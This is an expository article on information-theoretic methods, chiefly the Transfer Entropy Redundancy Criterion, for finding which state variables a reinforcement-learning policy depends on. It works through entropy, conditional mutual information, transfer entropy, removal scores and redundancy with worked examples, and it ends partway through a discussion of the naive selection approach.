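# Information-theoretic methods for finding which state variables a reinforcement-learning policy depends on

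## What does it mean for a policy to depend on a state variable?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The state usually consists of several numbers, called *state variables*, such as the speed of a vehicle. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, for every state it may observe. A *trajectory* is the record of the state and action at each step of one run. Trained agents often observe variables that their policies ignore, and a group of methods from information theory are meant to identify from trajectories which variables matter. The central method is the Transfer Entropy Redundancy Criterion (TERC). Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi introduced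 it in *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research published the revised paper, *TERC* (2026).

In Cart Pole, a standard practice problem, a pole is hinged to a cart on a frictionless track, and at each step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. In the version that the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page describes, the agent observes four variables: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. It earns a reward of 1 per step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. If the observation also includes a fifth number, drawn at random at every step, a well-trained agent should ignore it because it is unrelated to the pole. But it isn't obvious from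 outside which of its five inputs a neural network ignores. The task is to discover from records of states and pushes that the policy doesn't depend on the fifth variable, and perhaps that it doesn't depend on one of the other four either.

One reason to want such a list is to understand the agent. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should entrust it with a nuclear fusion reactor. The list is only a small part of an explanation, but an engineer can act on it, for instance if it shows that a controller relies on a sensor with a history of faults.

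The other reason is to save money, effort and computation. Mielniczuk (2022), in *Information Theoretic Methods for Variable Selection*, points out that some useful measurements are expensive or inconvenient to take. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems also tend to make the state larger than necessary, for example by stacking measurements from several past time points, because they do not know in advance what the agent will need. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential knockoffs for variable selection in reinforcement learning*, warn that this can slow learning and obscure the resulting policy. Smaller states also save computation after training. Westphal and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that agents on reduced states chose their actions up to 2.6 times faster.

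### Entropy and mutual information

The methods treat the action as a random variable $A$ and each state variable as a random variable $X_i$, with probabilities taken from the agent's trajectories. Westphal and colleagues train an agent on all the variables until its behaviour settles, then sample actions and variable values from the recorded steps.

The *entropy* of the action measures how uncertain an observer is about it before seeing anything else:

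$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a).$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An agent that always pushes left has an action entropy of 0. One that pushes left and right equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that pushes left on 90% of steps has 0.469 bits. The *conditional entropy* $H(A|X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for an observer who knows the value of $X$. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

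$$I(X;A) = H(A) - H(A|X).$$

It is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when $X$ and $A$ are independent. *Conditional mutual information* is the same subtraction for an observer who already knows some other variable $Y$:

$$I(X;A|Y) = H(A|Y) - H(A|X,Y).$$

This quantity is zero exactly when $X$ and $A$ are independent given $Y$, a property that, as Mielniczuk notes, the more familiar partial correlation coefficient lacks. The *chain rule* ties the two kinds of information together:

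$$I(X,Y;A) = I(X;A) + I(Y;A|X).$$

The information that a pair of variables carries about the action equals what the first carries alone plus what the second adds once the first is known. Either variable can come first, and $X$ and $Y$ may each stand for a group of variables. Since no term can be negative, observing more variables never reduces the information about the action.

A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let $X_1$ be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let the policy copy it, so that $A = X_1$. Let $X_2$ agree with $X_1$ on 90% of steps. One can think of $X_1$ as the true direction in which a pole leans and of $X_2$ as a cheap sensor that is wrong a tenth of the time. The records then look like this:

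| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $A$ | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 45% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% |

The action entropy $H(A)$ is 1 bit. An observer who sees only $X_2$ can guess the action correctly nine times in ten, which leaves an uncertainty of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits. So $I(X_2;A) = 1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits, which is substantial for a variable that the policy never uses. Seeing $X_1$ removes all uncertainty about the action, so $I(X_2;A|X_1) = 0$. By the chain rule, the two variables together provide 1 bit of information about the action, which is $1 + 0$ starting from $X_1$ or $0.531 + 0.469$ starting from $X_2$.

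The zero holds only because $X_1$ is among the recorded variables. If $X_1$ were left out of the table, $X_2$ would be the best available predictor, with 0.531 bits that no other remaining variable accounts for. Conditional mutual information always depends on which other variables were recorded.

### Three questions in one phrase

"The policy depends on this variable" can mean at least three things, and the same variable can pass one test and fail another.

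Dependence can mean that the state variable helps predict the recorded actions. This kind of dependence reflects frequencies in the data, so it can change with the situations the agent happened to encounter.

Dependence can also mean that the action would change if someone altered the variable and left the other inputs alone. This meaning concerns the policy as a function, including what it would do in states that never came up. Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $f(X_1,X_2) = X_1$, which never uses $X_2$. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among inputs, which requires filling in the inputs it treats as unknown. Filling them in with values that are likely given the known inputs gives $X_2$ credit whenever it correlates with $X_1$. Filling them in as though the inputs were unrelated gives $X_2$ no credit, but the calculation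 then includes combinations of values that could never occur.

In the coin-flip example the conditional measure also gave $X_2$ a zero, but it can give a zero to a variable that does affect the policy's actions. Suppose a Cart Pole policy steers away from the ends of the track. If the trained agent balances so well that it never drifts near an end, the cart's position makes no difference to any recorded action and its information is zero, although moving the cart to the edge would change the push. Beechey and colleagues give another example, in which a vehicle reads a road sign giving a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). One agent follows the direction alone. Another turns right if it reads either the word "right" or the distance of 10 miles. Both turn right every time when the whole sign is visible, so logs of that junction can't be used to distinguish them. If the direction is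 covered, the first agent picks a turn at random while the second still turns right.

The third meaning is that an agent needs the variable to earn high reward. At the same junction, in Beechey and colleagues' example, the left and right routes to the destination are equally long, so the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels. Conversely, a badly trained Cart Pole agent that always pushes left has an action entropy of zero, so no variable carries any information about its actions, even though the pole's angle matters a great deal for keeping the pole upright.

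Work on this third question often uses definitions that don't involve the agent's current policy. The 2023 preprint of *Sequential knockoffs* defines a "minimal sufficient state" as the part of the state under which the process remains a Markov decision process with the same reward function. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. Definitions based on high reward also differ among themselves. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns human-readable descriptions of the state, considers two conditions on a good description. The weaker condition is that the description separates any two states whose best actions differ. The stronger condition is that it separates any two states in which some action leads to a different expected total reward. Two Cart Pole states may have the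 same best action even though one is much closer to failure, and only the stronger condition requires the description to separate them. According to the paper, the weaker condition helps in learning a policy, but a guarantee that the resulting policy performs well requires the stronger one.

Beechey and colleagues make a similar distinction between an agent's behaviour and its outcomes, and add a third category, "predictions", meaning estimates of future reward. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same three categories. To measure a variable's influence on outcomes, the method hides the variable in one state. The agent acts there using the remaining variables and follows its original policy in every other state.

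Entropy and mutual information answer the first question directly, because they depend only on the recorded frequencies. Conclusions about altered inputs or about reward need a further assumption or experiment. The papers on TERC are not always careful about this distinction. In 2024, Westphal and colleagues aimed to find the smallest set of variables from which agents can learn optimal policies. That goal concerns reward, but they formalised it as finding the smallest set that predicts the actions as well as all the variables do. In their abstract that year, they said they would exclude variables with "no effect on the final performance of the agent". In the 2026 abstract, they instead said they would exclude variables that do not affect the agent's policy during learning, and they called the approach "policy-dependent". This wording is closer to what the measures can support, although "affect"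 still suggests the second question, about altered inputs, more than the first.

### Sufficient, irreducible and minimum sets

Whether a variable adds anything depends on which others are already known, so the natural object to look for is a set. Write $\mathcal{X}$ for all the recorded state variables and $S$ for some of them. The set $S$ is *sufficient* if it predicts the actions as well as the full set does:

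$$H(A|S) = H(A|\mathcal{X}).$$

By the chain rule, this is equivalent to requiring that the variables outside $S$ carry no information about the action once $S$ is known. A sufficient set does not have to predict the action perfectly. If a policy pushes towards the side the pole is leaning on 80% of steps, chosen at random, and the other way on the rest, 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the action remain even if the observer knows the whole state. A sufficient set only has to reduce the uncertainty to that amount.

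Sufficiency can also be understood in terms of behaviour. To define how an agent would act if it saw only some of the state variables, Beechey and colleagues average its action probabilities over all the states consistent with the values it sees, weighting each state by how often its policy visits it. They prove that no other policy limited to the same variables comes closer to the original in mean squared error. A set $S$ is sufficient exactly when this averaged policy matches the original in every state that the agent visits. An agent that sees only a sufficient $S$ could therefore, in principle, reproduce the recorded behaviour, though it might not be able to learn that behaviour from scratch.

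A sufficient set may contain unnecessary variables, as the full set does when it includes the random number. An *irreducible* set is a sufficient set from which no variable can be removed without losing information. To check that a sufficient set is irreducible, it is enough to try removing each variable on its own. Any set that contains a sufficient set is itself sufficient, so if a smaller subset were sufficient, removing some single variable would also leave a sufficient set. A *minimum* set is a sufficient set with the fewest possible variables.

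Every minimum set is irreducible, but an irreducible set can be larger than the minimum. Suppose the Cart Pole observation also included the horizontal position of the pole's tip, and the policy always pushed towards the side on which the pole leans. The pole's angle alone would be sufficient. The cart's position and the tip's position would also be sufficient together, because the difference between them gives the direction of the lean. Neither position is enough without the other, so the pair is irreducible, even though it has one more variable than the minimum set. Mielniczuk uses "minimal" for irreducible sets, while Westphal and colleagues use it for minimum ones. Mielniczuk also describes a looser target, the smallest set whose information about the outcome is within a chosen amount of the full set's. This target is often more practical because estimates from finite data rarely agree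 exactly.

Statisticians call these sets Markov blankets and Markov boundaries, names Judea Pearl coined in 1988. A *Markov blanket* of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, makes all the remaining ones independent of it. A *Markov boundary* is a blanket with no smaller blanket inside it. (*Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) gives both definitions, while Mielniczuk reserves "blanket" for what others call the boundary.) Because conditional mutual information is zero exactly when conditional independence holds, a sufficient set is a Markov blanket of the action and an irreducible set is a Markov boundary of it. Koller and Sahami first brought the idea into feature selection in 1996, according to *Causality-based Feature Selection* (2019). In *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (2010), Statnikov and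 Aliferis proved the corresponding result for genes, that a set used to predict a disease or other trait is maximally predictive and free of redundancy if and only if it is a Markov boundary.

The translation is useful mainly because the older theory gives a condition for uniqueness. Pearl proved that a variable has only one Markov boundary if the probabilities satisfy the *intersection property*. For two state variables, this means that if $X_1$ is irrelevant to the action once $X_2$ is known, and $X_2$ is irrelevant once $X_1$ is known, then the two together are irrelevant to the action. *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) notes that the property holds for strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of values has some chance of occurring.

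The action has a unique boundary if every combination of *state* values can occur, even though a deterministic policy rules out some combinations of state and action. Suppose there are two state variables, and changing either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone never shifts the action probabilities. Any pair of values can be reached from any other by changing one variable at a time, so the action probabilities are the same for every pair. This argument fails when the changes have to pass through pairs that never occur. Mielniczuk gives the simplest example, in which $X_2$ is a one-to-one function of $X_1$. Each variable is then sufficient by itself, so the target (here, the action) has two boundaries with no variable in common.

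In the coin-flip example, 90% agreement leaves all four combinations of $X_1$ and $X_2$ possible, and $X_1$ alone is the only boundary. At 100% agreement there are two boundaries, $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone. At 99.9%, $X_1$ is still the only boundary in theory, but its advantage over $X_2$ is only about 0.011 bits, which may be too small to detect with a modest data set.

Reinforcement-learning states are likely to break the condition. For example, if a designer stacks successive positions and adds a velocity computed from them, the observation contains an exact redundancy. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) observe in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* that distributions without the intersection property may have several boundaries. Westphal and colleagues accordingly define their target as any one member of a family of minimum sets. Two analysts with the same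 trajectories could therefore return different lists of variables and both be correct.

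## How is transfer entropy turned into a test of a single variable?

TERC is named after *transfer entropy*, a measure of how much the past of one process helps to predict another. Schreiber introduced it in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000) to improve on a simpler measure, the mutual information between one process now and another a moment earlier. That mutual information can be large even when neither process passes information to the other, because the two may share a history or respond to the same input.

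Two blinking lights illustrate the fault. Each has its own timer and switches between on and off every second, in step with the other, and an observer doesn't know in advance which state they started in. The observer can tell whether light 1 is on now from the state of light 2 one second ago, so the delayed mutual information is 1 bit, even though no signal passes between the lights. If the observer already knows the state of light 1 one second ago, light 2's earlier state adds no information.

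Transfer entropy gives the observer that memory. With one step of history, the transfer entropy from a process $Y$ to a process $X$ is

$$TE_{Y\to X} = I(Y_{t-1};X_t|X_{t-1}).$$

Transfer entropy is the uncertainty about $X_t$ for an observer who remembers $X_{t-1}$, minus the uncertainty left once that observer also learns $Y_{t-1}$. It is zero for the two timers. If light 2 instead follows a fresh coin flip every second and light 1 copies it one second late, the transfer entropy is 1 bit from light 2 to light 1 and zero in the other direction. Ordinary mutual information is the same in both directions. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (2011) gives the general form, which replaces the single previous values with longer stretches of each process's history.

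The idea is close to *Granger causality*, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. An analyst predicts $X$ by linear regression on its own past, then adds the past of $Y$ and checks whether the prediction error shrinks. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) proves that, for variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the two measures differ only by a factor of 2. In that case transfer entropy has a simple formula, which *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) states in bits:

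$$TE_{Y\to X} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\text{error variance without } Y}{\text{error variance with } Y}.$$

For Gaussian variables, if adding the past of $Y$ halves the variance of the prediction error, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. For non-Gaussian variables, transfer entropy can also detect nonlinear relationships that a linear regression misses. Transfer entropy and Granger causality both measure how much the past of $Y$ improves prediction, which does not establish that $Y$ is a cause.

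A third process can still make transfer entropy misleading, for instance by relaying a signal from $Y$ to $X$. *Causation entropy*, or conditional transfer entropy, also conditions on the past of other processes. *Information Flows?* (2015) explains that a process can have positive transfer entropy but zero causation entropy if it acts on the target only through a recorded intermediary.

### The removal score

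*Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning* carries the same before-and-after comparison over to states and actions. The target is the action $A$, the variable under test is $X_i$, and the observer already knows the other state variables, written $\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i}$. The *removal score* is the increase in uncertainty about the action when $X_i$ disappears from the full set:

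$$\Phi_i = H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i}) - H(A|\mathcal{X}).$$

Since $H(A|S) = H(A) - I(S;A)$ for any set $S$, the entropy of the action cancels:

$$\Phi_i = I(\mathcal{X};A) - I(\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i};A).$$

The chain rule splits the first term into $I(\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i};A) + I(X_i;A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i})$, which leaves

$$\Phi_i = I(X_i;A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus i}).$$

The removal score is therefore the conditional mutual information between the variable and the action, given all the other variables. It can't be negative, which Westphal and colleagues also prove directly with Jensen's inequality. A variable satisfies TERC if its score is greater than zero.

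In the coin-flip example of the previous section, the policy copies $X_1$, and the sensor $X_2$ agrees with $X_1$ on 90% of steps. Without $X_1$, an observer has only the sensor and is left with 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the action, so $\Phi_1 = 0.469$. Removing $X_2$ adds no uncertainty, so $\Phi_2 = 0$. The test is right about both variables, but $\Phi_1$ is less than the 1 bit that $X_1$ reveals about the action, because the sensor can supply the other 0.531 bits.

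In general the scores don't add up to the total information in the state. Conditioning on the other variables subtracts the information they already supply. *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* points out that it also adds the information that appears only when $X_i$ and the others are known together. If the state contains an exact copy of $X_i$, then $X_i$ scores zero, even if the policy reads it at every step.

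### Why it isn't transfer entropy

TERC's score shares its algebra with transfer entropy, but the observer starts with different knowledge.

| Measure | What the observer already knows | What the observer then learns |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | The target's past | The source's past |
| Causation entropy | The target's past and the past of other processes | The source's past |
| Removal score | The other state variables at the same step | The tested variable at the same step |

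The last row omits the target's past, here the agent's earlier actions. Leaving it out can completely change the answer.

Suppose that the environment draws a fair bit $X_1$ at the start of each episode (one run of the task), holds it fixed until the end, and shows it to the agent at every step. It could be a flag for which of two goals is active. The policy sets $A = X_1$ every time, and the other state variables are unrelated to the bit. From the second step onwards the previous action reveals the bit, so an observer who remembers that action has no uncertainty left:

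$$H(A_t|A_{t-1}) - H(A_t|A_{t-1},X_1) = 0 - 0 = 0.$$

Schreiber's transfer entropy is therefore zero. The removal score uses steps from many episodes, half with each value of the bit, and does not condition on the previous action. The uncertainty about the action is 1 bit without $X_1$ and zero with it, so $\Phi_1 = 1$ bit.

*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) gives a close analogue in which one process drives another, and a coupling parameter sets how reliably it does so. At zero coupling there is no influence, and the transfer entropy is correctly zero. In the limit of perfect coupling, the driving process keeps its value forever and the second process copies it. The transfer entropy is then zero again, although the paper argues that any measure of causal influence should be at its maximum.

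The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose the environment draws a new coin flip $X_1$ at every step, and $X_2$ is again the 90% sensor. The previous action no longer gives any information about the next one. If the current sensor reading counts as the source's past, because the agent sees it before acting, the transfer entropy from the sensor to the action is 0.531 bits. But the sensor's removal score is zero, because the observer already knows $X_1$. Causation entropy would also be zero if it included $X_1$ among the other processes.

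Leaving out past actions is reasonable when the goal is to find a policy's inputs. A policy that takes only the current state as input uses the fixed bit again at every step, and conditioning on past actions would hide that dependence. The name "transfer entropy" is still misleading, because readers who know Schreiber's measure will expect a different calculation.

The score does account for past actions when the designer includes them in the state. For the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect, Westphal and colleagues build the state from both players' moves in recent rounds, so the score for one round's moves is conditional on the agent's own moves in the other rounds.

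*Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) applies transfer entropy proper to decision-making agents, looking for policies that minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary task cost and the transfer entropy from states to actions. If the measure conditions on the agent's whole history of actions, the fixed-bit policy has a transfer entropy of 1 bit at the first step and zero afterwards, however long the episode lasts. The measure is therefore sensible for penalising new information that reaches the controller, but poor for finding which inputs the controller reads at step 100.

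### How the policy's randomness changes the score

A removal score also depends on how randomly the agent acts, even when the policy uses the same single variable. For example, a Cart Pole policy might choose its push based only on which way the pole leans, where the pole leans each way equally often and no other variable reveals the direction. If the policy always pushes towards the lean, the direction has a score of 1 bit. If it does so on a random 80% of steps and pushes the other way on the rest, 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the action remain even when the direction is known, and the score falls to 0.278 bits.

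With discrete actions the score at least has a ceiling. It can't exceed the entropy of the action, which is at most 1 bit when there are two possible pushes. Continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, have no such ceiling. Consider a policy of the form

$$A = wX_1 + g(\text{other variables}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $w$ is the weight on $X_1$, $g$ is any function, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, independent of the state. Let $X_1$ also be Gaussian once the other variables are known, with variance $v = \mathrm{Var}(X_1|\text{others})$. An observer who knows only the other variables faces a Gaussian action with variance $w^2v + \sigma^2$. Learning $X_1$ reduces that variance to $\sigma^2$. For continuous quantities, entropy takes a form based on probability densities, and a Gaussian with variance $s^2$ has entropy $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e s^2)$.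 Subtracting the two entropies gives

$$\Phi_1 = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{w^2v}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

This is the error-variance formula from above, with the other state variables in place of the target's past. With $v = 1$, the scores for a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.1 are:

| Policy noise $\sigma$ | Score when $w = 1$ | Score when $w = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 bits | 0.007 bits |
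| 0.1 | 3.33 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 3.33 bits |

Reducing the noise from 1 to 0.1 raises the first score from 0.5 to 3.33 bits, while the policy's average response to $X_1$ stays the same. Noise also affects comparisons between variables, since a tenfold difference in weight produces a 70-fold difference in score at the highest noise level in the table but only a twofold difference at the lowest. So twice the score doesn't mean twice as important to the policy, and the scores of two agents shouldn't be compared without checking how randomly each one acts.

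The score also depends on $v$, the part of $X_1$'s variance that the other variables don't explain. If $X_1$ has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 with another Gaussian state variable, then $v$ is about 0.02. With $\sigma = 1$ and a weight of 1, the score drops from 0.5 to 0.014 bits.

Noise also complicates comparisons across training, since agents often begin by acting almost at random. Pendulum is a practice task in which the agent swings a pendulum upright and balances it by choosing a continuous torque. Westphal and colleagues report negligible scores for every variable in the first quarter of training on this task, which they attribute to the agent's mostly random actions. A later rise in a variable's score could mean that the policy has come to respond more strongly to that variable, has become less random, or both.

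### Deterministic policies with continuous actions

As $\sigma$ approaches zero in the Gaussian formula, the score grows without limit. This also happens with many nonlinear policies and non-Gaussian variables. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) prove that when a target is an exact function of its inputs, the conditional mutual information between the target and one input, given the others, is either zero or infinite for a wide class of functions under mild continuity assumptions.

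The result applies to a deterministic policy if the action can still take a continuous range of values once the other variables are known. Some policies with continuous action spaces don't meet this condition. For example, a controller that always applies full torque in one direction or the other uses only two values, so its scores cannot exceed 1 bit.

An infinite score doesn't show how strong a dependence is. Bian and Bollt compare the functions $u + v$ and $100(u + v)$, keeping only the part of each result after the decimal point. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, both scores are infinite, although one would expect less information to flow through the second function. If an observer knows $u$ and $v$ to two decimal places, the first result is known to within 0.02, while the second could be anything from 0 to 1.

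TERC only needs to separate zero from positive scores, so in theory it still works. However, tiny errors in a sensor can change a score from zero to infinity. Suppose a deterministic policy sets a continuous action equal to $X_1$, and the state also contains a second sensor that measures the same quantity. The score of $X_1$ is zero if the second reading is an exact copy, but infinite if it differs by continuous random errors of a millionth of a unit. No practical data set could support such a fine distinction between zero and positive scores.

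Estimates from real data are always finite, and Bian and Bollt note that much of the literature treats positive estimates as artefacts of finite sampling. Adding noise to the function makes the true value finite but not necessarily meaningful. In their example, the input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the function multiplies it by a whole number $d$ and keeps the fractional part. With uniform noise of amplitude $\epsilon$, the mutual information is $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ for every $d$, so it depends only on the noise.

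They propose rounding the variables to a grid instead. With 300 grid cells, the mutual information in the same example is $\log_2 300 - \log_2 d$, or 7.23 bits for $d = 2$ and 4.91 bits for $d = 10$. The function that scrambles its input more now has the lower value. A grid ten times finer would add 3.32 bits to both figures, so the difference between them is meaningful, but the absolute values depend on the grid. Their general formula for such cases is still a conjecture supported by numerical examples.

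For Pendulum, Westphal and colleagues train the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a learning algorithm that normally draws continuous actions from a probability distribution. This randomness keeps the scores finite, but their size then depends partly on how random the agent's actions still are when they are recorded.

### From trajectories to a diagram

Westphal and colleagues pool the steps they sample from an agent's trajectories, keeping each state with the action taken in it. Shuffling the steps would leave every removal score unchanged, but it would destroy transfer entropy in Schreiber's sense, which compares consecutive steps.

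The score depends on which steps are pooled. In the 2024 description, sampling takes place after convergence but from "training trajectories", so it is unclear whether steps from early in training belong in the pool. Suppose half the steps come from an agent that acts at random and half from its later version, which copies a fair bit drawn at every step. The action then matches the bit on 75% of the pooled steps. If no other variable shows which version was acting, the bit's score is 0.189 bits, compared with 1 bit for the final policy alone.

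Pooling can also create dependence that no single version of the policy has. Suppose a Cart Pole agent always pushes left early in training and always pushes right later. The cart will tend to be on the left in the early records and on the right in the late ones, so its position predicts the push even though neither version uses it. Recording new trajectories from the finished agent, with learning switched off, would avoid both problems. Westphal and colleagues also calculate scores separately for each quarter of training, which reduces the mixing of policy versions but does not eliminate it.

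They draw the results as a *Bayesian network*, a loop-free diagram whose nodes are random variables and whose arrows show directed dependencies. In their Secret Key Game, the agent sees a list of numbers and tries to guess a secret that depends on only three of them. The diagram has arrows to the action from those three "keys" and none from the other numbers. Another diagram is for a Prisoner's Dilemma game against an opponent that defects only after four defections in a row. The state includes nine past rounds, and their method selects three of them.

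Such a diagram summarizes which variables passed the test, but it can suggest more than the removal scores establish, because the scores don't show which arrows should connect the state variables. In a standard Bayesian network, state variables with arrows only into the action would be independent of each other. They are independent in the Secret Key Game, which draws its numbers at random, but not in Cart Pole, where the cart's position and velocity are related, or in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where good play against this opponent repeats in a cycle.

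### From the 2024 preprint to the 2026 paper

The definitions used here come from the preprint that Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi posted on 21 January 2024. Its abstract and that of the journal version, which Westphal and colleagues published in 2026, both describe the criterion as a test of whether entropy passes from state variables to actions during training. The 2026 version adds "observable" before "state variables", which matters because the score can only account for recorded variables.

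The stated benefits changed more than the description of the test. Westphal and colleagues dropped the reference to final performance and revised their claim about efficiency. In 2024 they said that removing variables results in "more sample efficient learning", meaning that an agent needs less experience to learn a task. In 2026 they place the gains "at retraining and inference time on the reduced state", where inference means choosing actions after training. The later claim is more accurate, because an agent must learn with the full state before anyone can calculate the scores. The method doesn't make that first training run more efficient, so the gains have to come from later runs or from using the trained agent.

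The largest reported speed-up at inference is 2.6 times, for the Secret Key Game with 50 numbers. With 25 numbers, the speed-up is 1.47 times. It is 1.25 times for Lunar Lander, a task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and 1.05 times for Pendulum.

The 2026 abstract also describes the approach as "agnostic to the underlying learning algorithm". The procedure works with any algorithm that leaves a record of states and actions, but the sizes of the scores can differ between algorithms because some leave more randomness in their policies than others.

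## Why do redundant variables defeat the test, and how is a minimal set found?

A variable with an exact copy in the state has a removal score of zero, so testing each variable against the full set can discard a quantity that the policy uses. For example, suppose a state has four variables. $X_1$ is a fair coin flip, which the policy copies, so $A = X_1$. $X_2$ and $X_3$ are unrelated random numbers, and $X_4$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, as might happen if two parts of a system log the same sensor.

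| Variables the observer knows | Uncertainty about the action |
|---|---|
| All four | 0 bits |
| All except $X_1$ | 0 bits |
| All except $X_4$ | 0 bits |
| All except $X_1$ and $X_4$ | 1 bit |

$X_1$ and $X_4$ each score zero because the other still reveals the action. The random numbers also score zero, because they are irrelevant. An analyst who keeps only the variables with positive scores therefore discards every variable, and with them the one bit of information about the action.

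This failure occurs only when the redundancy is exact. If a sensor agrees with $X_1$ on 90% of steps, or even on 99.9%, the score of $X_1$ falls but stays positive, so the analyst correctly keeps only $X_1$. At 100% agreement, the score reaches zero and the analyst discards both variables.

A compact state should keep exactly one of two duplicate variables. Westphal and colleagues point out in *Information-Theoretic State Variable Selection for Reinforcement Learning* that some existing measures of variable importance would keep both and others would keep neither.

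### Perfect conditional redundancy

Westphal and colleagues define two variables as *perfectly conditionally redundant* when either can go without loss but both cannot. For $X_1$ and $X_4$ the condition is

$$H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus 1}) = H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus 4}) = H(A|\mathcal{X}) < H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus\{1,4\}}).$$

This definition is sound, but they introduce it with a formula that appears to contain a mistake. They credit the formula to a 1996 paper by Milan Paluš. For two variables it reads

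$$CR = H(A|X_1) + H(A|X_2) - H(A|X_1,X_2).$$

They describe $CR$ as a conditional version of total correlation, Satosi Watanabe's measure of how strongly several variables depend on each other. Conditional total correlation has the target and the sources the other way round:

$$H(X_1|A) + H(X_2|A) - H(X_1,X_2|A) = I(X_1;X_2|A).$$

The two expressions give different answers. If $X_1$, $X_2$ and $A$ are three independent coin flips, the variables are useless for predicting the action, and conditional total correlation is zero, but $CR$ is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ both duplicate the action, they are perfectly redundant, but $CR$ is zero. The minimum of $CR$ is $H(A|X_1,X_2)$, because neither of the first two terms can be smaller than the third. Westphal and colleagues call this value the maximum and write that perfect redundancy brings $CR$ to it.

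Total correlation conditioned on the action doesn't measure redundancy either. It is also zero for two duplicates of the action, because an observer who already knows the action learns nothing about one variable from the other. A measure of redundancy has to capture the information that both sources reveal about the target. *Directed Redundancy in Time Series* (Østergaard, 2024) describes one that takes the information from the less informative source for each value of the target, then averages over those values. It gives 1 bit for two duplicates of a fair coin and zero for two unrelated variables.

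Even that measure compares only amounts of information. Østergaard warns that two independent sources may therefore look redundant even when they give different information about a target. Suppose the action has four equally likely values, numbered in binary, and two state variables each record one of the two digits. Each digit supplies 1 bit, so the measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, although the digits have nothing in common. The definition of perfect conditional redundancy avoids this error because it also depends on what happens when variables are missing. Removing either digit raises the uncertainty about the action from 0 to 1 bit, so neither digit is redundant. The algorithms use this definition and never calculate $CR$, so the apparent swap does not affect them.

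Redundancy can also hold between groups. A state might record an angle and also its sine and cosine. The angle supplies the same information as the other two together, but neither the sine nor the cosine is enough alone. For two groups $P$ and $Q$ with no variable in common, the condition becomes

$$H(A|\mathcal{X}) = H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus P}) = H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus Q}) < H(A|\mathcal{X}_{\setminus(P\cup Q)}).$$

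An irrelevant variable can join either group without disturbing this condition. To keep such variables out, Westphal and colleagues require that every member of a group be needed once the other group has gone. Writing $R$ for the variables in neither group, they require

$$H(A|R\cup P) < H(A|R\cup P_{\setminus p}) \quad\text{for every } p \text{ in } P,$$

and the same for $Q$. Their name for the combined definition is "constrained perfect conditional multivariate redundancy"; *constrained redundancy* will do here. The extra requirement looks like housekeeping, but it later undermines two of their theorems.

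### When is it enough to test each variable once?

The simplest selection method tests each variable against the full set and keeps those with positive scores. Westphal and colleagues call this the naive approach and write the resulting set as $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$. They state in Lemma 1 that $\mathcal{X}_\Phi$ always loses information if the state contains constrained redundancy.

The lemma is correct, as a short proof shows. Suppose groups $P$ and $Q$ are redundant. Removing all of $P$ does not increase the uncertainty, so removing any one member of $P$ does not increase it either, and every member of $P$ has a score of zero. The same holds for $Q$. The naive approach therefore discards both groups, which, by the definition of redundancy, increases the uncertainty.

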